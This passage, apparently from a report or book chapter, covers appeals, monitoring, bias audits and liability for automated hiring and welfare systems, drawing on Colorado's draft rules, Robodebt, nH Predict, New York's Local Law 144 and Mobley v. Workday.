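The August draft requires most of this. If a score was a main reason for the refusal, the notice must disclose the score and the data behind it. The notice must also describe any human reviewer's role and name any factor that led to automatic rejection. If missing information caused the refusal, the notice must specify what was missing.

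An employer that cannot explain the main reasons for a decision does not comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, concludes in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that a tool is unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor cannot supply those reasons. Employers therefore have a strong reason to ask vendors about explanations before they buy.

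The details may still change before the attorney general adopts final rules, which are due by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw wants employers to disclose categories of data instead of the score itself, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant's score and two deductions reveal little about a model, though a competitor who collected thousands of notices might learn more. The October draft would also make companies name each data source, which Crenshaw calls unworkable where data passes through several brokers. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

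Employers will quickly see the risk in sending the good notice, which gives a woman written evidence of a penalty for career breaks. An employer that is afraid to send it should reconsider the deduction.

### Correction and the second look

A right to correct data would help an applicant whose CV the software misread, for example by missing a job or reading 2025 as 2015, but not the bookkeeper, whose four-year gap is real. The August draft would make the employer run the decision again with the right data and tell the applicant the result. If the employer got the data from somebody else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough to establish the error.

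Under the draft, the second review should, where feasible, go to someone who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer may not use automated decision software, must be protected from retaliation, and must give reasons that address the applicant's evidence.

The reviewer's task depends on the complaint. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer can have it repaired and run again. If it used the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would normally consider evidence the applicant supplies.

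One of the draft's examples shows how this could go wrong. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, and closes the matter. The same check would not help the bookkeeper, because the software that assessed her may also have worked as designed. She would have to argue that a career break is the wrong factor to use, and she can only do that if the notice told her about the deduction.

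Employers can also refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable", but under the draft they must prove that it isn't. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A lost interview probably falls outside that presumption. Even so, cost would be a weak reason to refuse a review here. If 200 rejected applicants a week ask for a review and each review takes eight minutes, the work takes about 27 hours, less than one recruiter's working week.

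### What appeal figures can and cannot measure

Suppose the employer has sent 10,000 refusals, of which 800 were wrong. Two hundred people appeal and 120 of them win. If every successful appeal was justified, the process has corrected:

120 ÷ 800 = 15 per cent of the errors

The other 680 people remain wrongly rejected. The employer could still report that 60 per cent of appeals succeed, although the true error rate is 8 per cent. The appeal success rate therefore does not prove that the process is generous or that the system is terrible.

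Without the figure of 800, the appeals would show only that the error rate was between 1.2 and 99.2 per cent. The 120 successful appeals mean that at least 1.2 per cent of the refusals were wrong, the 80 failed appeals mean that at least 0.8 per cent were right, and nobody has checked the remaining 9,800.

The success rate of appeals can rise while appeals become a worse safeguard. If the employer made the appeal form so tedious that only 50 people appealed, and 45 of them won, the success rate would rise to 90 per cent while the share of errors corrected fell to 5.6 per cent.

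Appeals can also add bias. Suppose the 800 wrong refusals affect 400 men and 400 women, but 100 of the men appeal and only 20 of the women. If all 120 win, 300 men and 380 women are still wrongly refused.

The employer can get a usable estimate of the number of wrong refusals by reviewing a random sample of those nobody appealed. If 21 out of 300 are wrong, that is 7 per cent, or about 686 of the 9,800 unappealed refusals. Adding the 120 successful appeals gives about 806 errors. With a sample of this size, the true total could lie between roughly 520 and 1,090, which is still a far narrower range than the appeals alone can give.

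### Medicare Advantage and nH Predict

American health insurance shows the same pattern on a large scale. Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run but government-funded and mostly cover people over 65, often require doctors to request approval before treatment. The health policy organisation KFF counted nearly 53 million decisions on these requests in 2024. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those refusals and won 80.7 per cent of the appeals, at least partly.

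Appeals therefore changed about 9.3 per cent of all refusals, or about 380,000. By the same reasoning as before, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3 to almost 98 per cent.

A random sample gives a much better idea of how often refusals are wrong. The inspector general of the US health department examined refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The review covered an earlier year and checked only the coverage rules, but its figure is far below 80 per cent, probably because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and doctors often send better paperwork the second time. None of these figures separates refusals that involved software from the rest.

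The difference matters in the lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days of therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died.

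The complaint puts the tool's error rate at more than 90 per cent, because insurers or judges reversed that share of the refusals that were appealed. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. That would prove about 180 errors but leave the other 99,800 refusals unexamined.

The low appeal rate is arguably the more serious allegation. A patient who needs a nursing home today may be too ill to appeal and unable to pay while waiting, so an insurer could save money even if it lost nearly every appeal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. He also excused the claimants from first completing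 Medicare's appeals process, but did not assess whether the 90 per cent figure was accurate.

### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act made appeals much easier for users of online platforms. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons and let the user complain to it for free. It must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, usually at little or no cost.

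In early 2026 the European Commission reported that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions at the first stage since 2024, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30 per cent. However, platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so most go unchallenged.

Far fewer people reach the second stage. The independent bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. These users had often already lost an internal complaint, which suggests that companies miss many errors when they review their own decisions. The overturn rate can't be used to estimate how many, because users who persist, like the patients who appeal, are not a random sample.

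Removing a post usually does less harm than refusing someone a job, although a small business can lose its customers when its account is suspended. Employers could copy the design by giving a reason with every refusal and putting a complaint form one click away.

### Robodebt

Individual appeals work worst when one mistake affects everybody. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed back welfare payments from people whose income the software had calculated as too high.

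Australia calculated benefits for each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The software wrongly divided people's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage, but most people on benefits have irregular earnings.

For example, a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. He then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. He earned nothing while on the benefit, so he was entitled to all of it. But the software averages his earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut his benefit by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of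 A$5,850 that he does not owe.

Officials had used averages before, but they had also checked with employers. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the discrepancy themselves, often with payslips from several years earlier. If they had lost the payslips or never saw the letter, the agency relied on the average. This reversed the burden of proof, because the agency treated a guess as a debt unless the person, who was poorer and less informed than the agency, could refute it.

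Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled that averages could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for the person concerned, did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, and went on using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of false debt could not find out about the rulings.

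The scheme ended only after people took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was not valid, and it stopped relying on averages alone. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. It could do this without hearing each case because the method itself was flawed and the records showed whose debts depended on it. The Dutch recovery agency, by contrast, has had to assess parents one by one.

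In June 2021, the Federal Court approved the first settlement of a class action over the debts. It found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. That averages around A$4,100 claimed per person, too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds.

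A royal commission then obtained documents and testimony that the claimants had never seen. Its report of July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and said that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. The claimants used this evidence to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025, ten years after the scheme started, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. No sum could make up for the losses of families who told the commission that relatives had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

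### Reaching people who do not appeal

An appeal helps more if the decision does not take effect until the appeal is over. Robodebt collected money from people who were still disputing the debt, and Dutch parents lost their payments before anyone had reviewed their files. Colorado's August draft would suspend a refusal "where possible" while the employer corrects data or reviews the decision. In the EU, a person who disputes the accuracy of her data can have its use restricted while the company checks it, but this does not stop an employer from filling the vacancy.

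Agencies can afford to keep paying benefits while people appeal. For example, an agency might plan to stop payments of €500 a month, and 200 people might appeal, with each appeal taking 45 days. If the agency keeps paying and 80 people lose, they will have received a total of €60,000 that it may have to claim back. The 120 who win will have avoided going without a total of €90,000 during their appeals. The agency could make exceptions where there is strong evidence of fraud, as long as a person has checked it.

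An employer cannot leave every post unfilled for 45 days. It can reserve a few interview places, as in the good notice, or send applicants who win their appeal straight to interview for the next similar vacancy. With 10,000 applications a week, such a vacancy should come up soon.

After a successful appeal, the employer should check whether the same fault affected other applicants. If the bookkeeper wins because the software penalised her career break, the employer can remove that deduction and rescore the other applicants refused that week. Perhaps 400 of them had the deduction, and 90 would have reached 75 points without it. The employer should contact those 90 without waiting for them to appeal, because most do not know they have grounds to.

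How far back an employer can reopen refusals depends on its records. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years, while the AI Act requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Privacy law, however, pushes employers to delete rejected applicants' CVs once they no longer need them. An employer that wants to be able to reopen refusals should therefore set a fixed retention period in advance, tell applicants about it, and restrict access to the files. If it no longer has the files, it can still write to the people affected and invite them to apply again.

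Whoever maintains the software should also learn of reversals. The employer can record the reason for each one and pass it to the vendor. A rule could require a check of the whole system after, say, three reversals for the same reason. The department behind Robodebt had the tribunal's reversals and reasons in 2017 but did not act on them for more than two years.

However, retraining the software only on successful appeals would be a mistake. In the earlier example, 100 of the 120 winners were men, so their cases would mainly train the software to recognise men it had underrated. The vendor should also use the errors found in the random sample, which includes people who never complained.

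## Monitoring and auditing a system in use

An employer can find and rescore all the rejected applicants who lost points for a career break only if it kept the right records when it made those decisions. It needs the same records to notice that a system has changed since release, and an outside auditor needs them to check the employer's claims.

### What to record

| Record | The bookkeeper's file | What someone can check with it |
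|---|---|---|
| Version of the software and its instructions | 4.2 | Whether an update changed the scores |
| Inputs, as the software read them | Job titles, dates, qualifications, postcode | Whether it misread her CV |
| Score and largest deductions | 61; 12 points for the break, 6 for the certificate | Who else had the same deduction |
| Cut-off on that day | 75 | Whether everyone faced the same one |
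| Reviewer, time spent, files opened | Recruiter 3, 72 seconds, CV not opened | Whether a person really reviewed the refusal |
| Decision and any override | Refusal confirmed | Whether overrides favour one group |
| Appeal, result and reason | Reversed, career break | Which faults recur |
| Later outcome | Hired, rated after a year | Whether the score predicted anything |

The employer should store data on sex, ethnicity and other group characteristics separately, so that recruiters never see it. A version number in the record is useful only if the vendor can still run that version. If the ranking system uses another company's language model, the record should also identify that model, because its maker may change it even if the vendor changes nothing.

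The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification. An employer that wants the log to include the cut-off and the recruiter's actions has to put that in the contract or record them itself. The Act also sets a minimum of only six months for keeping logs. If an employer deletes everything after six months, a yearly auditor will have records of only half the year's decisions.

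### How results drift

The ranking system's results can change even if nobody at the employer alters the system. The table shows the effects of changing one thing at a time in the earlier example, where men average 60 points, women average 57 and the cut-off is 75.

| Change | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| More women with career breaks apply, and women's average falls to 55 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
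| The vendor's update raises men's average to 61 | 8.1% | 3.6% | 0.44 |
| The employer raises the cut-off to 78 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.50 |

To tell these causes apart, the employer can run the same 500 old applications through the system every month. If their scores change, the software has changed; if not, the cause is the applicants or the cut-off.

### A monthly check with an alarm

Suppose the employer has corrected the system, and 5 per cent of applicants now pass in every group. In four weeks it receives 40,000 applications, 800 of them from an ethnic minority. It sets an alarm for any month in which a group's impact ratio falls below 0.8. Chance will almost never set off this alarm for women, who submit 20,000 of the applications. About 40 of the minority applicants should pass, and the alarm goes off if fewer than about 32 do. Chance alone will set it off for them in roughly one month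 in ten. With twenty groups of this size, the employer would get about two false alarms a month and would soon stop investigating them.

The alarm should therefore depend on the size of the group. The employer can divide each month's gap in pass rates by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

With a pass rate p of 0.05 and groups of 800 and 39,200, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 0.78 percentage points. An alarm set at 1.96 standard errors produces a false alarm in 5 per cent of months for one group. With twenty independent groups, at least one false alarm occurs in 64 per cent of months. Dividing each group's 5 per cent false alarm rate by twenty reduces that to about 5 per cent of months, but the employer then needs almost twice as much data to detect the same gap as reliably.

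Small gaps that persist are easier to catch with a running total, a method known as CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each month the employer adds the gap, measured in standard errors, and subtracts an allowance for chance:

new total = old total + gap − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

If the gaps are 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.5, the total rises to 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.1. With the alarm level at 4, the alarm goes off in the fifth month, although no single month looked unusual. At these settings, a group with no real gap triggers a false alarm about once in 336 months, so twenty such groups trigger one about every 17 months. A steady gap of one standard error triggers the alarm after about eight months on average. A single-month alarm with the same false alarm rate would take about 25 months to detect that gap.

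Eight months is still a long time. At that gap, about 50 people from the minority would have lost an interview before anyone noticed.

Researchers have barely tested these alarms on discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) simulated drift in 21 combinations of model and subject area, after applying a correction for bias. In nine, the alarm went off almost at once because the correction had never brought the disparity below the chosen limit of 0.1. In five others, it went off after seven to eight steps of drift, and in the remaining seven it never did. In one of those seven, the disparity rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13, which was over the limit but not by enough for the running total to set off the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each drift, so the counts show how the alarm behaves, not how often real systems go wrong. *KAISEN* (2026),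 which uses CUSUM on medical risk models, calls this work an "initial probe". Software for this kind of monitoring does exist, such as the tool in *FairMon* (2026), which plots error rates by group while a system runs.

### New York City's compulsory audits

An employer that monitors its own automated tools can withhold bad results. New York City tried to prevent this with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it.

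The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined independence in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the city does not approve auditors. An auditor who reports bad results might not be hired again.

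The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. In the rule's own example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If the tool scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

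Comparing scores with the median can hide the effect of the employer's cut-off. In the running example, the median is 58.5, and 56 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women score above it. An auditor who treated the software as a scoring tool would publish a ratio of 0.79, but the ratio at the real cut-off of 75 is 0.54.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must still publish its size and its selection or scoring rate. This makes sense for small employers, where a single selection can change a group's ratio noticeably. In the rule's example, 7 of 17 Native American women are selected and their ratio is 0.79; one more selection would raise it to 0.90. But an employer with 520,000 applications a year could leave out the ratio for a group of 10,000 people, many more than a reliable test needs.

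The law also leaves out a lot:

- It covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit need not look at age or disability.
- It does not ask how many suitable people the tool rejects.
- It does not settle whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.
- It requires no action on a bad result. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms this, while reminding employers that discrimination law still applies.
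- It puts no duty on the vendor, although the vendor usually controls the model and its training data.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. In DCWP's example, recruiters pick ten applicants to interview, and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

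The law would cover the bookkeeper's employer, because the recruiter sees only her name, the score and the mark. If the employer also gave recruiters the CV and declared that the score counted no more than experience, the same software would fall outside the law. No outsider could check whether recruiters weighed the score and experience that way. The Colorado statute has a much lower threshold for coverage.

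For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot calculate how many employers comply, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that it is exempt, or may not use such a tool.

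Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some employers avoided the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This protects applicants from biased tools, but they may instead be screened by recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

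### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the team could find up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found only nine such ratios among 386, but the two results differ less than they seem to, because an audit with many ratios is more likely to contain a low one. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are low, and they occur independently, more than a third of audits with 20 ratios will contain at least one. Some low ratios also come from very small groups, so the 53 per cent is not the share of tools that discriminate.

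Missing data on applicants is a bigger obstacle. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the city bars auditors from inferring it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a applicants, of whom s pass, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true pass rate lies between:

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women pass, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.90, and the sex of another 400 applicants is unknown. If all 400 were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 32 per cent and the ratio 0.64. If all 400 were women who passed, the ratio would be 1.21. Where the researchers could calculate these limits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They think it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If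 the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share would fall to 28 per cent.

Many reports also reveal little about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs and use different cut-offs. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appear to contain some of the same results. About one report in six used invented "test data", and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, a method that would find no bias in any tool.

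The date the employer began using the tool was missing from 86 per cent of the audits. Without that date or a version number, a reader cannot tell whether a ratio changed between 2023 and 2024 because the vendor changed the tool. Some employers also posted the new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the old one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, which would be a cheap way to preserve earlier audits.

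### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received very few in that period, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. But better call routing would help only people who know they have something to report. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but the refusal the bookkeeper received did not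 mention software.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the publication of results. All 32 companies were already known to have published an audit, so the review missed the employers most likely to be breaking the law, those that use a tool and publish nothing.

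Six months earlier, in June 2025, then-Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first" approach (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have supplied expertise, but the Comptroller found that DCWP rarely asked for it when judging individual tools.

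DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that hardly looks for violations will find little evidence of them. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP promised to track complaints properly and check each year whether employers had renewed their audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

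The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in an autumn 2026 speech Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws. One of the agency's first big cases was a lawsuit against a delivery platform over its couriers' wages, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, among other preparations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

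Other lawmakers have adopted only parts of the law. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut's new act includes the law's notice requirements but not its mandatory audits.

### Impact assessments and public registers

Most other instruments apply to public agencies. They reveal that a system exists and what it is for, but rarely how its results differ between groups.

| Instrument | What it reveals | To whom |
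|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Purpose, people affected, risks, human oversight, complaint procedure | The regulator; for most public bodies, a summary goes to the public |
| Canada: algorithmic impact assessment | Answers to a questionnaire, and an impact level from I to IV | The public |
| Dutch and UK registers | Purpose, data, role of the human | The public |
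| US federal rules for high-impact AI | A list of uses; the tests and risk assessments mostly stay inside the agency | Partly the public |

A private employer would rarely have to do an Article 27 assessment. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties, so there is no record of compliance yet. Dutch experience suggests the duty will need enforcement. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 AI systems they reported.

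Canada's assessment has more practical effect because the impact level determines what the agency must do next. At the two highest levels, for example, a human must make the final decision. The directive has applied to new federal systems since 2020, but by spring 2024 the government had published only about 20 assessments, and academics had counted 303 automated tools across federal agencies. Many of those tools make no decisions about people and need no assessment, so the number of missing assessments is smaller than the difference between the two counts.

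Registers fail in a similar way. The Court of Audit found that only 5 per cent of the Dutch systems were in the national register, which was voluntary. The UK made its register compulsory for government departments in 2024, but it held only 33 records in January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. New York City's agencies reported 23 tools to the city in 2020, but only 16 of them appeared in the public list (City & State, 2023). In August 2026, a follow-up by the State Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 advice on governing its AI (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

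An incomplete register can still be useful. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check let outsiders compare the city's claims with the journalists' findings. But outsiders can't conclude anything from a missing entry, for the same reason that they can't from a missing audit in New York.

Rules issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 require US federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems, assess their effects, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were then to stop using any system that did not meet the rules, unless the agency's own AI chief granted a waiver. The rules depend on agencies classifying their systems correctly. In 2023, Congress's audit office found that 15 of 20 agencies had published incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI uses under earlier rules.

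### Audits from outside

Outsiders have uncovered more about actual discrimination than any of these filings shows. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores, and Obermeyer and colleagues had hospital records that let them compare patients' scores with how ill they were. Neither investigation depended on a company deciding that a law covered it.

From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. In 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the students whose lawyers they had contacted were from migrant families. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to repay students.

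*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) later examined the profile with data on more than 250,000 students. The researchers tested a method for auditors who have no data on ethnicity. Software finds clusters of people whom the system treats unusually badly, and the auditor looks at what they have in common. The clusters pointed to the known disparity between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background. The method can only identify groups to investigate, because a cluster may have a high score for a legitimate reason.

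DUO cooperated with the researchers, but auditors often face restricted access to data and disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor, according to the study. Outside auditors also choose which systems to audit based on the information they can obtain, and a private employer's ranking system is much harder to examine than a public agency's risk model. They can still test such a system with invented applications if the employer's terms and local law allow it, but they can see the cut-off, the overrides and the results for real applicants only if the employer kept those records and agrees, or is compelled, to hand them over.

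## Who is liable, the maker or the user of the system

A court can order an employer or a vendor to hand over records that neither would show an outside auditor, but a rejected applicant first has to decide whom to sue. The employer will say that the software ranked her, the vendor will say that the employer chose the cut-off and sent the refusal, and both can blame the recruiter who confirmed the refusal.

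A recruiter who uses an automated system can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame for not noticing that a valve was stuck open, although a light on their control panel suggested that it had closed.

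### The possible routes

| Route | Who pays | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law, against the user | Deployer | Worse treatment, or an unequal effect without sufficient justification |
| Discrimination law, against an agent | Provider, as well as the deployer | The same, and that the deployer delegated part of the decision |
| Privacy law in the EU and UK | Either or both | A breach of the law that caused damage |
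| US consumer-reporting law | Either, for its own duties | A report on the person, and a missed duty such as notice |
| EU product liability | Manufacturer | A defect that caused injury, damage to property or loss of data |

Under Connecticut's new rule, an employer that deploys an automated tool cannot use it as a defence to a discrimination complaint. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. That probably overstates the change, because the US Supreme Court had already said in 1978 that employers cannot escape federal discrimination law by delegating to someone else. The Connecticut rule saves complainants from arguing over whether the employer can blame the software, but it does not make the vendor pay.

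Under the GDPR, both the employer that uses a hiring system and the vendor that supplies it can be liable for harm to a job applicant. If both are responsible for the same damage, the applicant can claim the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. A vendor that only processes CVs on the employer's instructions is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored those instructions.

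New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. They apply to software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could claim under them, but they do not compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss.

### Mobley v. Workday and the agency theory

The main American test of a vendor's liability is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. No court has yet decided whether its tools discriminate.

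Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in San Francisco on 21 February 2023. He did not sue the employers that had rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegation that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none. He alleged that one refusal arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and that another came from Hewlett Packard, for a job with much the same requirements as the contract role he already had there.

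Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. He had not specified whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a combination, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024). In his amended complaint, he also argued that Workday was an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported him. This was before the federal retreat on indirect discrimination.

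Lin ruled on the new complaint on 12 July 2024 and rejected the employment-agency theory for good, because federal law defines such an agency as one that "procures" employees, which means finding candidates for an employer. Mobley had found the vacancies himself and dealt with Workday only once he applied.

Judge Lin allowed the agency theory to proceed. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held outside companies liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is such a function. She relied partly on Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

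She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the software's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also pointed out that without agency liability, some intentional discrimination would leave no one liable. If a vendor deliberately built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges and did not tell its customers, the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know, and the vendor would not be liable because it was not the employer.

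Workday cited an earlier ruling by the regional appeals court that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. Lin replied that Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and that its customers do not control it as tightly as an employer controls its staff. The appeals court's ruling would protect the bookkeeper's recruiter from a federal claim for damages, but the recruiter could still be disciplined.

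Mobley lost his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not amount to intending them. His claims of indirect discrimination went ahead. Lin found it plausible that the software was the cause, since employers in many industries had rejected him and all of them used it. A judge must assume at this stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling settled only that Mobley could sue Workday on this theory.

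### The age collective

Four other applicants over 40 supported Mobley's request to turn the age claim into a collective action. A collective action covers only people who opt in, whereas a class action normally covers everyone who fits the description unless they opt out.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective of people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Under her definition, a person was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the person automatically.

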